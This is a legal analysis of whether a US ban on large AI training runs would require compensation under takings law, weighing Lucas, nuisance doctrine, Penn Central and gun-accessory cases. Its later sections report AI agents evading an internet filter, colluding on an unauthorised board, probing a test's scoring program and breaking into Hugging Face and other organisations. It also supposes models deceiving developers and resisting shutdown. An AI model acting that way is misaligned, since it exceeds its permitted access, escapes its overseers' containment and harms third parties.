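The nuisance inquiry comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. A judge would start with how much harm the owner's plans threaten to do to public land and resources or to nearby private property. The judge would also consider the activity's social value and whether it suits the place, since a brickyard that bothers nobody in open country may be intolerable in a suburb. Finally, the judge would consider how easily the owner, the government and the neighbours could avoid the harm.

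These factors fit disputes about land better than they fit AI, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous wherever the company trained it. But Scalia introduced them with the words "among other things", so a judge could also consider dangers beyond the neighbourhood.

### The power plant on the fault

One example in the opinion is useful to a government that wants to ban AI training. Scalia imagined a company that learns its nuclear power plant sits on an earthquake fault. The government could order the company to remove everything from the site without paying compensation, even if this destroyed the land's only productive use.

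In this example, the government imposes a total loss because of a risk of disaster, before any earthquake has happened or anyone has been hurt. The company's good faith in building the plant makes no difference, because Scalia wrote that such a use "was always unlawful", even if nobody knew it at the time. An AI developer that honestly believed its training runs were safe would be in the same position if a court later found that they were not.

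He also noted, in a parenthesis drawn from a comment in the *Restatement*, that "changed circumstances or new knowledge" may make a previously permissible use unlawful. This is a response to the argument that AI training must be lawful because nobody objected to it for years. If researchers found next year that models above a certain size deceive their developers and resist correction, a court could treat that as new knowledge about a familiar activity.

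But the comparison with the power plant has a serious weakness, because the parties in an AI case would dispute whether the danger exists at all. With the plant, geologists can show a judge the fault and records of earthquakes on other faults, and engineers know roughly what a ruptured reactor does to the surrounding area. Scalia cited a law review article for his examples but no decision in which a court had closed such a plant, and he did not say how probable the earthquake had to be. A government lawyer would certainly quote the passage, but it doesn't prove that a disputed forecast is enough to avoid compensation.

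### Long practice and permitted rivals

Other parts of the same discussion favour the developer. Scalia wrote that if similar owners have long used their property in a particular way, this ordinarily suggests that the common law does not forbid that use. AI companies have trained large models openly for years, with investors' money and the government's knowledge. Dozens of models had passed MIRI's limit by mid-2025, and no court appears to have held that training any of them was a nuisance.

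The government could reply that a judge can learn little from the older runs about runs a hundred times larger. This is a good reply for a ban that starts well above the largest runs companies have already done, but a much weaker one for the MIRI limit, which would forbid training that had become common by the time the draft appeared.

The government's case is also weaker if the law lets similar owners continue the use. Lucas's neighbours could keep their houses, which made it hard to argue that a house on his lots would be a nuisance. A ban on all large training runs would avoid most of this problem. Exemptions could bring it back, especially if Congress let a favoured company or government laboratory carry out the same kind of run. MIRI's possible exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars are easier to defend, provided the exempted models are less dangerous.

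A developer with a half-finished training run might object that rivals that finished before the ban can still sell access to their models, which resembles Lucas's complaint about the neighbouring houses. The government would answer that running an existing model is a different activity from training a more capable one, which is true on MIRI's account of the danger.

### Four justices who disagreed with the reasoning

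Justice Anthony Kennedy voted for Lucas but thought nuisance law was too narrow a limit on what a modern state may forbid. He would have asked whether the total loss went against the owner's reasonable expectations, judged by the whole legal tradition. He conceded that this test is partly circular, because owners expect whatever courts tend to allow.

An AI ban would fare better under Kennedy's test than under Scalia's, because Kennedy's allows new laws about new dangers and the developers' public warnings would count against them. But Kennedy also objected that South Carolina had waited until most of the other lots had houses on them and then placed the whole burden on the few that remained. An AI ban that stopped newcomers after the leading companies had trained their models would have a similar flaw.

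Blackmun accused the majority of launching "a missile to kill a mouse". He doubted that the lots were worthless, since Lucas could camp on them, live on them in a trailer or sell them to the neighbours. He also thought the Court had broken with its precedents. Courts normally presume that a legislature has its facts right unless someone proves otherwise, and the brewery in *Mugler* had not been a common-law nuisance.

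Blackmun's best argument was that nuisance law has the same harm-benefit problem. Judges who decide whether something is a nuisance have to decide whether it is harmful, which is what Scalia did not trust the legislature to do. Blackmun saw "nothing magical in the reasoning of judges long dead". Scalia answered that precedents leave judges some leeway, but much less than a legislature has when it writes the justification for its own law.

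Scalia's answer is reasonable for beach houses, because American courts have decided thousands of disputes about land. It is less convincing for AI, because there are no decisions on AI training. A judge would have to reason from cases about explosives stores or polluting factories, and two honest judges could easily reach opposite results. The exception would therefore constrain judges least in cases where the government most needs it.

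Justice John Paul Stevens called the total-loss rule arbitrary, because an owner who loses 95 per cent of a property's value may get nothing while one who loses everything is paid in full. Scalia replied that an owner just short of a total loss can still sue under the Penn Central test. Stevens also feared that the decision would freeze the common law. If a state decided to ban asbestos cigarettes, he wrote, it would now have to be prepared to compensate the manufacturers. He added that guaranteed compensation encourages developers to invest too much when they can see that the law may change.

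Stevens would have paid more attention to whether a law applies generally or singles out a few owners. In response, Scalia conceded in a footnote that "perhaps" a general law that destroys the value of land without being aimed at land can never be a compensable taking, citing the alcohol ban in *Mugler*. A ban on AI training is also aimed at an activity, and it would apply in a rented office as much as in a company's own data centre. The concession is tentative, but it may help the government more than the earthquake example, because it does not require proof that training was already a nuisance. Scalia also remarked that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, which matters for chips and model weights.

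Justice David Souter would have dismissed the case without deciding it, because he too doubted that the lots were worthless. He thought the nuisance exception would rarely matter because a court that stops a nuisance usually leaves the owner other uses for the property. He found it hard to imagine property that could only be used to create a nuisance. A half-trained model might be such property if no one wants it except to finish the forbidden training.

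### What happened on remand

The U.S. Supreme Court left South Carolina's courts to decide whether state law had already barred Lucas from building. Five months later, the South Carolina Supreme Court found in *Lucas v. SC Coastal Council* (1992) that it had not. The state could not name any common-law basis for stopping him, and the court found none in its own research.

By then the legislature had amended the Act to allow special permits, so Lucas might still get permission to build. The court therefore treated the taking as temporary and sent the case back for a trial judge to determine his actual losses from 1988 to the date of its order. The state later settled by buying the lots and then sold them for housing, which weakened its claim that houses there would cause serious public harm.

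A temporary taking could be expensive in the AI industry. If Congress repealed a ban after losing in court, the government would still owe compensation for the time the ban was in force. A developer could lose a lot in two years, because its chips lose value quickly and its foreign competitors may have kept working.

### Where governments have won since

The background-principles exception has been more useful to governments than the result for Lucas suggested. Scholars cited in *The Public and Wildlife Trust Doctrines and the Untold Story* think the Court may have created a much wider exception than it intended. South Carolina won several later coastal cases without having to prove that anyone was about to commit a nuisance. It relied instead on who owned the land, on existing regulation or on the owner's lack of reasonable expectations.

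Sam McQueen bought two lots on artificial saltwater canals in North Myrtle Beach in the early 1960s, for $2,500 and $1,700. He left them empty for thirty years while the water eroded them. In the 1990s the state refused to let him build retaining walls and fill the land behind them, because the lots had become tidal wetlands. Nobody disputed that this left him with no economic use of the lots. An official who heard the case awarded him $100,000, based on his testimony that he had received offers of $50,000 for each lot.

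In *McQueen v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (2000), the state first argued that owners have no right to change the natural character of their land if this injures others, a rule its courts had adopted in 1984. The South Carolina Supreme Court held that this broad rule was no longer valid after *Lucas*. McQueen still lost, because his long neglect showed that he had no serious expectation of building.

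The U.S. Supreme Court told the state court to reconsider in light of *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), which concerned owners who buy land already under regulation. In *McQueen v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (2003), the South Carolina Supreme Court reached the same result for a different reason. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds land beneath tidal waters for the public. When the tide gradually covers private land, ownership passes to the state. The court attributed any taking to "the forces of nature" rather than to the regulation, according to the opinion as quoted in the South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *McQueen Takings Case*.

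This rule is much more definite than the maxim about not injuring others, because an official can find the high-water mark and see whether a lot lies below it. The rule is also very old. When the South Carolina Attorney General (2003) relied on *McQueen* later that year, the question was whether an applicant needed something like a grant from the English king to rebut the state's claim to an island. McQueen's supporters at the Washington Legal Foundation complained in *South Carolina Supreme Court Rejects Property Rights Claim in Major Takings Case* (2003) that the state had avoided paying although its regulation destroyed the whole value of his property. That is true, but it would also be true of the lakebed and the power plant in Scalia's examples.

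Victoria Wooten, who owned a lot in the same neighbourhood, won $59,000 in a lower court. The South Carolina Supreme Court reversed the award in 1999, partly because of testimony that most of her lot was already protected tidal land before she applied to fill it. The court relied on an earlier case in which it had found no taking because the restriction predated the owner's purchase. *Palazzolo* later weakened that kind of defence.

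The federal government did worse in a New Jersey wetlands case. Loveladies Harbor, a property company, bought 250 acres on Long Beach Island in 1958 and developed most of it before the modern wetlands rules existed. After years of argument, the state agreed to let it build 35 houses on the last 12.5 acres. The Army Corps of Engineers, which also had to approve the work, refused permission in 1982, reducing the value of those acres from $2,658,000 to $12,500.

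In *Loveladies Harbor, Inc. v. United States* (1994), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of the full $2,658,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The trial court had found that nuisance law could not have prevented the filling. The appeals court also thought it would be unfair to let New Jersey block the project through the federal permit process when the state had already acknowledged that it lacked the power or the will to stop the work itself.

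The Federal Circuit would also hear appeals in AI takings cases, so this reasoning could matter. A developer would cite the permits, tax breaks and public contracts that officials had given its data centres, and argue that the same work could not have been a nuisance all along. The government's best answer is the parenthesis about new knowledge. The government would need to show what it had learned since it encouraged the investment, and warnings that were already public by then would not help much.

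Existing regulation has also defeated takings claims. Miller and Abram (1993), in *A Survey of Recent Takings Cases in the Court of Federal Claims*, describe a savings bank that the government seized under rules adopted after its owner had bought it. The owner received no compensation because the government had long supervised banks closely, so anyone entering the business knew it might take over a badly run one. Miller and Abram, who had filed a brief supporting Lucas, objected that some judges were denying compensation on the basis of older laws that had little to do with the new restriction. Their main example was a decision about a disused railway that officials had turned into a bicycle trail. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 1996.

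AI training has no comparable history of close supervision, and no old rule of property law gives the public a claim to a developer's chips. To fit a training ban within the *Lucas* exception, the government would probably have to prove a nuisance. The federal government failed to do so in *Loveladies*, as did South Carolina against Lucas.

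## Which rule applies to data centres, chips and model weights

A developer could lose its claim without any court deciding whether AI training is a nuisance. The nuisance exception in *Lucas* applies only to claims that a regulation has left land with no economic use. If the company's property is not land, or still has some economic use, the government probably does not need the exception. The claim then falls under the *Penn Central* test, where a danger to the public helps the government's case even if it is not a nuisance.

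Much of what a developer owns is movable goods, such as chips and servers, or information, such as model weights and training methods, rather than land. Lawyers call movable goods personal property.

### Eagle feathers and unsold goods

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lucas*, Justice Scalia distinguished land from personal property. Governments have traditionally kept close control over commerce, he wrote, so owners of personal property ought to expect that a new regulation may make it "economically worthless", at least where its only productive use is to be sold or made for sale. The remark was a dictum, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case, but later courts have relied on it.

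Developers could use the parenthesis to argue that Scalia never meant to include equipment. His description fits a chipmaker's unsold stock exactly, but a developer uses its chips more like factory machinery. The argument would help only if the equipment had become worthless, which is unlikely.

Scalia cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) for the remark. Some traders owned Native American artefacts decorated with feathers from eagles and other birds killed before federal law protected them. The government let the traders keep and transport the artefacts but banned all sales. Justice William Brennan described ownership as a bundle of rights and held that destroying one of them was not a taking, because the traders could still give the artefacts away, leave them to their heirs or perhaps charge people to see them. A developer would keep more rights under a ban on large training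 runs, since it could also sell its chips or use them for other work.

Brennan's reasoning also helps a government that can't tell dangerous property from safe property. Nobody can reliably date a feather, so a dealer could pass off feathers from a freshly killed eagle as old ones. The traders suggested documents and appraisals instead of a complete ban, at least for artefacts that experts could date. Brennan answered that Congress was free to choose the method it found most effective. The difficulty of telling dangerous property from safe property also justifies MIRI's limit on computing power.

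He also relied on the Prohibition cases and wrote in two footnotes that it did not matter whether Congress had acted under its war power or the Prohibition amendment. This removes much of the doubt about using those cases to defend an ordinary statute. Courts have continued to apply the decision to eagle feathers, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Timothy P. Kornwolf*.

### The data centre as land

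A data centre is land with a building on it, so the total-loss rule could apply, but not while the site can still be used for permitted work. The site may be worth much less than before the ban, especially if the company paid extra for fast chip-to-chip connections that only large training runs need. That partial loss falls under the Penn Central test.

Under the MIRI draft, a site could fall idle if its owner had to switch off chips that inspectors could not verify. The owner could presumably still install equipment that inspectors could check, or sell the building.

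A temporary ban would be even harder to describe as a total loss. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule for total losses to a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe, because the land would recover its value once the freeze ended. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill looks much like that freeze.

### Seizing property and entering it

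The analysis changes if the government takes the chips for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a New Deal programme that kept raisin prices up by making growers set aside part of their crop for the government. The share was 47 per cent in one season and 30 per cent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over any raisins, and the government fined them the value of those raisins plus a penalty, a total of nearly $700,000.

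Chief Justice John Roberts held that the government must pay when it takes someone's goods, just as it must when it takes a house. When the government's lawyers cited Scalia's remark about personal property, Roberts replied that people may expect new rules about their goods but do not expect officials to take the goods away. He accepted that the government could have limited how many raisins growers sold, with the same effect on their income, without this being a physical taking.

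The legal result of an AI ban could therefore depend heavily on how the government enforced it. Forbidding a company to train on 100,000 chips is like limiting raisin sales, but moving the same chips into a national AI project would be like taking the raisins. The government would then normally owe the company the chips' market value, however good its safety reasons.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) is the equivalent case for land. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a physical taking, because the state had taken away the farmers' right to keep people out.

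Developers might use *Cedar Point* to challenge the inspections of data centres that the MIRI draft would require. The argument is weak against ordinary inspections, because Roberts wrote that the government may generally make health and safety inspections a condition of a permit, and that it takes nothing when it enforces an existing limit on the owner's title. But the draft would also admit Chinese inspectors alongside American ones, which has no obvious precedent. Still, the compensation for admitting a few inspectors would be small compared with the losses from the ban itself.

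### Bump stocks and magazines

An order to destroy chips would fall between a restriction on use and a seizure, because the owner loses the property entirely but the government gains nothing it can use. The most relevant recent cases are about gun accessories that people bought lawfully and then had to give up, and the owners have mostly lost those cases.

A bump stock is a sliding rifle stock that uses the gun's recoil to fire shots in quick succession. In 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas. The Justice Department then decided that the devices were machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986, and gave owners until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in. Roy McCutchen and a gun shop destroyed theirs and sought compensation.

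The trial court in *McCutchen v. United States* dismissed the claim because the bump-stock rule protected public safety. The Federal Circuit affirmed in 2021 on the narrower ground that the 1986 ban was older than the devices, so their owners had never acquired a right to keep them. Between 2008 and 2017 the firearms agency had issued ten letters stating that various bump stocks were legal, but its handbook warned that the agency could correct such letters, and the court held that they gave owners no lasting right.

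A developer today can point out that no such statute existed when it bought its chips. The Federal Circuit stressed that the machine-gun ban was "very specific" and described how the forbidden devices worked, and distinguished it from laws that only state a broad goal. Congress's general power over commerce would not be specific enough. However, if Congress banned certain AI systems now and an agency later decided which training runs the ban covered, companies that bought chips in between would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

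The Federal Circuit deliberately left open whether a new ban on possessing goods can be a taking when its purpose is safety, and whether an order to destroy goods is a physical taking. It would have to answer both questions if Congress ordered the destruction of chips or weights. One judge agreed only with the result and would have decided the case on public safety. He objected to applying *Lucas* to bump stocks at all, since that might give weapons a protection meant mainly for land, and he noted that the court had applied the total-loss rule to personal property only "on occasion". It is therefore not quite settled, in the court that would hear a developer's appeal, that the rule applies only to land.

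The court in *McCutchen* also assumed that the bump-stock rule was valid. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a bump stock is not a machine gun, so McCutchen had given up his property under a rule the department had no power to make. The reasoning about older statutes still stands, but *Cargill* shows the risk of stretching an old law to cover a new technology.

Maryland banned a wider group of "rapid fire trigger activators" in 2018. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held in *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Hogan* (2020, on Justia) that the owners had not stated a takings claim. The majority reasoned that owners did not have to "turn them over to the Government or to a third party", as quoted in *Court Uphold's MD's Taking of Rapid Fire Trigger Activators* by Maryland Shall Issue, the gun-rights group that lost the case. Courthouse News reported Judge Stephanie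 Thacker's view that the law only made the devices "worthless" where it applied. Judge Julius Richardson dissented because he thought that forcing owners to give up their property was a physical taking even if the state did not keep it.

The Fourth Circuit's reasoning depends on who ends up with the property, so it would favour the government in an AI case whether the risk of extinction was one in ten or one in a million. It is also the least satisfying of the reasons courts have given, because a state could apply it to anything. The Hornes would have been no better off if the government had ordered them to burn their raisins rather than hand them over.

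California bans magazines that hold more than ten rounds, including those people already owned. A trial judge found a taking in 2019. The full Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2021, because owners could alter their magazines, sell them to a dealer or move them out of the state. It also doubted that a state must pay every owner whenever it bans another item, such as a drug. In 2025 it upheld the law again by seven votes to four and relied on its earlier ruling to dismiss the takings claim, according to the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, which backs the lawsuit (NRA-ILA, 2025).

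The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit took a similar view of Rhode Island's magazine ban in *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024). Owners had 180 days to modify their magazines, transfer them lawfully or surrender them. The court treated the ban as a restriction on dangerous property, not an appropriation like the one in *Horne*.

AI developers might not be able to sell their chips abroad, because the MIRI treaty is meant to control chips in other countries too. A company ordered to destroy its chips could therefore argue that it is worse off than a Californian who can take his gun magazines to Nevada. If the company could keep the chips and use them for something else, the comparison would favour the government.

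The Supreme Court may eventually settle the issue. The owners in the California case have petitioned it to decide whether the law violates the Takings Clause as well as the Second Amendment (SCOTUSblog, *Duncan v. Bonta*). As of October 2026, the justices had considered the petition at more than 24 private conferences without deciding whether to hear the case (The Western Journal, *Ban That's Swept Up Countless Gun Owners Could Finally Perish*).

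The Supreme Court has agreed to hear two cases on bans of AR-15 rifles, with argument set for 2 December 2026, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026). AmmoLand's *Supreme Court AR-15 Case May Put Magazine Bans in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the Court limited those cases to the Second Amendment. In July the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit also struck down New Jersey's magazine ban under the Second Amendment, according to AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Split Could Push California Magazine Ban Before Supreme Court* (2026). If gun owners keep winning on that ground, courts will not need to decide whether a state must compensate them, and AI developers will not learn from these cases whether they would be owed compensation for a ban.

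None of the rulings from the other appeals courts binds the Federal Circuit. The property-law blog inversecondemnation suspects that in decisions like *McCutchen*, judges go through many "analytic twists and turns" to avoid making the government pay for something that has become toxic. This may be unfair to the Federal Circuit, which gave a fairly ordinary reason, but judges probably would try to avoid awarding compensation for a ban on AI that many people think could kill everyone. They may find it harder to deny compensation for a large cluster of chips, which costs billions, than for a bump stock, which costs a few hundred dollars.

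### Model weights and training methods

Weights are harder to classify than chips. As Musser explains, copyright probably does not protect them, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and patents cover only some AI inventions. Developers therefore rely on trade secrecy, which protects valuable information only as long as its owner keeps it secret. Trade secrecy can also cover training methods and how a company selects its data. A company that has published its weights for anyone to download could not bring a claim based on trade secrecy in them, because they are no longer secret.

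The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its test data to sell pesticides, and the agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and could publish some of it. Whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 a statute guaranteed secrecy, so Monsanto could reasonably expect it. Monsanto had no good claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the law gave companies notice of how the EPA would use their data.

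Under a ban on training, a company can still keep competitors from seeing its weights and methods, and the Court in *Monsanto* considered this ability to exclude others central to a trade secret. The methods may lose most of their market value, but that loss comes from regulation.

The reporting rules in the MIRI draft are more exposed to a trade-secret claim, because the inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs might learn how a developer trains its models. Under *Monsanto*, Congress could weaken any claim by stating in advance who would see the information. The developer might cite *Horne* in response, where Roberts refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for the owner's property. But he distinguished *Monsanto* because it involved dangerous pesticides, whereas raisins are a healthy snack. The government would argue that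 frontier AI is much more like the pesticides.

Erasing weights would raise the question about destruction that the Federal Circuit left open. If officials instead copied the weights for a government laboratory, the company might still have its own copy, so *Horne* would not fit neatly. *Monsanto* would fit better, because the company would have lost control over who could use its secret.

It is also unclear whether the total-loss rule covers information. Musser describes how the two judges in the majority in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) disagreed about this when they struck down the Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. One judge thought that disclosure was a total loss because it destroys the secret. The other thought that only land could qualify, but found a taking under the Penn Central test. The Federal Circuit has declined to say whether the rule extends to intangible property,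 as the concurring judge in *McCutchen v. United States* noted. The question would matter most to a company left with half-trained weights that it could not lawfully finish or sell.

### How danger counts under the Penn Central test

Most developers would have to rely on the Penn Central test, where the danger would count as part of the character of the government's action. Courts originally used this factor mainly to distinguish a physical invasion from a programme that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". They have since used it to consider a restriction's purpose. Musser reasonably calls its meaning "often mysterious".

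A developer could argue that the danger of AI development should not affect whether compensation is owed. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court stopped deciding takings claims by asking whether a regulation substantially advances a legitimate purpose, because the answer does not show how heavy the burden is or who bears it. A ban can be wise and still put an unfair share of its cost on a few companies. This is a good argument, but the Federal Circuit has continued to give weight to preventing harm.

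It did so in *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009). Around 1990 officials traced outbreaks of salmonella poisoning to farms belonging to Rose Acre, a large egg producer in Indiana. When tests found the bacterium in a hen house, the company could no longer sell that house's eggs fresh and had to sell them for pasteurisation at a lower price. This lasted about two years. Even infected hens lay mostly clean eggs, so the rule restricted many eggs that would have harmed nobody.

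The Court of Federal Claims twice awarded Rose Acre millions of dollars, and the Federal Circuit overturned both awards. The trial judge had compared the loss with the company's profit on the eggs, which made the loss look enormous because egg producers have thin margins. The appeals court preferred to compare it with the eggs' value, which had fallen by only about a tenth. It also gave considerable weight to the purpose of protecting people from a disease that had already made some ill. AI developers could face the same dispute about measurement, because a cancelled training run may eliminate a company's expected profit for the year but only a modest part of the value of its chips.

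The Yanceys, who bred turkeys in Virginia, won compensation. When avian influenza broke out in the 1980s, the Agriculture Department imposed a quarantine that stopped them from shipping their birds and hatching eggs to buyers. Their flock never caught the disease, but they could not keep feeding turkeys whose eggs they could not sell, so they sold the flock for slaughter and lost about three-quarters of its value. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit upheld the award, although nobody doubted that the quarantine served an important purpose.

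Both measures protected against a real disease, but inspectors had found salmonella in Rose Acre's own hen houses, while the Yanceys' turkeys were healthy. The Yanceys also lost a far greater share of their property's value. A developer whose training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP but showed no other sign of danger would compare itself to the Yanceys. If its earlier models had deceived their operators or resisted shutdown in tests, the government could compare it to Rose Acre.

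The government would object that a vet can examine a turkey, but nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet. This is a serious answer to *Yancey*, and the feather case supports it. The objection also gives the judge a reason to consider the size of the possible harm as well as its probability, because under a balancing test a small chance of extinction can count without proof that it makes training a nuisance. Neither the egg case nor the turkey case offers much help in deciding how much that chance should count against a loss of several billion dollars.

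## Whether AI training fits the definition of a public nuisance

To use the *Lucas* exception, the government would probably have to prove that the training was already a nuisance. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers comes fairly close to the usual definition of a public nuisance, but a training run that stays inside its data centre does not. MIRI's limit would forbid many such runs.

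### What counts as a nuisance

A private nuisance interferes with someone's use and enjoyment of their land without physically entering it. For example, a data centre's generators might be a private nuisance if they kept the neighbours awake. Private nuisance law is little help to the government, because it protects people's interests in land, and a dangerous AI would threaten everyone, wherever they lived.

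Public nuisance is broader. Section 821B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* defines it as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. A judge may find an interference unreasonable because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, or because a statute or regulation already forbids the conduct. Continuing conduct or lasting effects can also count against a defendant who knows or should know that the conduct significantly affects the public.

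The AI ban itself could not serve as that statute, because under *Lucas* only earlier law counts.

A public right belongs to everyone in common. In the *Restatement*'s example, polluting a stream is not a public nuisance if it only deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of clean water, but it is one if it kills the fish in a navigable river or closes a public beach. A developer would probably be wrong to argue from this that human extinction is just a very large number of private injuries, because public safety has long been a public right. Storing explosives in the middle of a city, for example, is a textbook public nuisance, even though each death in an explosion would be a private injury.

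Sections 826 to 831 contain the rules for deciding whether an interference is unreasonable. They are written for private nuisance, but courts also apply them to public nuisance.

| Section | Rule | Use in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| 826(a) | The harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct | The government's main argument about extinction |
| 826(b) | The harm is serious, and the business could pay for it and carry on | None for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay |
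| 827 | The weight of the harm depends on its extent and type, the value and suitability of the use it disrupts, and how easily the victims could avoid it | Favours the government if the danger is real |
| 828 | The usefulness of the conduct depends on its social value, its suitability to the place and how hard the harm is to prevent | Mostly favours the developer |
| 829 | The defendant acted out of malice or indecently | None |
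| 829A | The harm is severe, and too great to bear without compensation | Damages after an accident |
| 830 | The harm is significant, and the defendant could avoid it without undue hardship | Fits careless testing of AI agents |
| 831 | The conduct does not suit the neighbourhood | Little, because a dangerous model is dangerous anywhere |

These rules apply when the interference is intentional, which means the defendant wants it or knows it is substantially certain to follow. A developer intends to train its model but not to harm anyone, and it usually believes it won't. If the interference is unintentional, section 822 requires the government to show negligence, recklessness or an abnormally dangerous activity such as blasting.

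Blasting may be the better comparison for AI. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, judges consider how likely and how great the harm would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place and what it is worth to the community. Only a few companies train the largest models, and supporters of a ban think no known precaution would make a superintelligence safe. Unlike the danger of blasting, however, the danger of AI is disputed.

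The government must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm. Many courts add that the defendant must have controlled whatever caused the harm when the harm occurred.

### A training run on its own

Training an AI model is a very long calculation run inside a building. The developer controls all of it and can stop it at any time, so control is the easiest element of public nuisance for the government to prove.

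Interference is the hardest element to establish, because a training run by itself affects the public only by using electricity and water. For anyone to die, the run would have to produce a dangerous model, the model would have to get out or be put to use, and every later safeguard would have to fail. The developer could also argue that a competitor would have trained a similar model anyway. That is a weak defense, since two factories that poison the same river can both be liable, but it makes causation harder to prove. Because the government's whole case would concern a future harm, it would depend on how probable a court requires such a harm to be.

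In practice, training is not always isolated from the outside world. Developers now train models partly by letting them act as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Sending questions to a chatbot injures nobody, but the incident means a developer can't simply assure a judge that nothing leaves its premises during training.

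### Agents that broke into other people's systems

The government has much better evidence of interference from tests of finished or nearly finished models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

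METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

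Anthropic had similar accidents. In July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics.

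These incidents satisfy most of the definition. The harm has already happened more than once, and the chain of causes is short. A company started some agents, and the agents broke into a computer. The company ran the test, so it can hardly deny that it was responsible for controlling it. Section 830 fits well too, since disconnecting a test properly from the internet costs little compared with training a model. After the first break-in, the company also knew what could happen if it carried on in the same way.

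It is more doubtful that the break-ins affected a *public* right, because a burglary at one company is ordinarily a wrong to that company alone. The government could answer that Hugging Face and RubyGems supply software to very many programmers, so an attack on them affects the public much as blocking a harbour does. It could also point to federal law, which has criminalised unauthorised access to computers since the 1980s. But that crime requires intent, and a company that learned of the break-in afterwards would say it had none.

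If the government won on all of this, a court that found that badly contained agents were a nuisance would order the company to contain them, and perhaps to stop testing until it could. The court would have no obvious reason to forbid every training run above 10^24 FLOP, including runs by companies whose agents had never attacked anybody. Under *Lucas*, then, the break-ins might excuse the government from paying compensation for a strict containment rule, but not for a ban.

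A government lawyer would argue that a company unable to contain 1,200 agents in a test will not be able to contain a superintelligence. That is a reasonable worry, but it is an inference from a break-in that killed nobody to the behaviour of a far more capable system that does not exist yet. The containment claim does not need this inference, because Hugging Face can describe what happened to it.

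### Misuse by other people

The government might instead argue that a trained model is a nuisance because criminals or terrorists will use it. The harm would then depend on another person's decision, a point developers already use in their defense. Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company replied that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). These do not appear to be nuisance suits, but developers could make much the same argument about other people's crimes in a nuisance case.

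A developer's control over its model depends on how it offers the model. If customers use it over the internet, the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back.

Manufacturers' loss of control over their products after sale was one of the main issues when states sued drug companies over opioids, the addictive painkillers that have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson after a trial in 2019, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The court reasoned that selling a product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer generally loses control of a product once it is sold, and that nuisance law could make the manufacturer liable for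 that product forever. It also did not want nuisance law to displace the ordinary law on defective products.

The Ohio Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2024 in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*. Two counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The court held that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of products. The court was interpreting one state's statute, so the ruling has less bearing on nuisance law elsewhere.

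Both opioid rulings would hurt a government that based its case on misuse. They are less of an obstacle to a claim about training, because a company that is still training a model hasn't sold it yet and has full control over it. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT isn't a product could also be awkward for the company, because a developer would have to argue that it sells a product to get the protection of these rulings.

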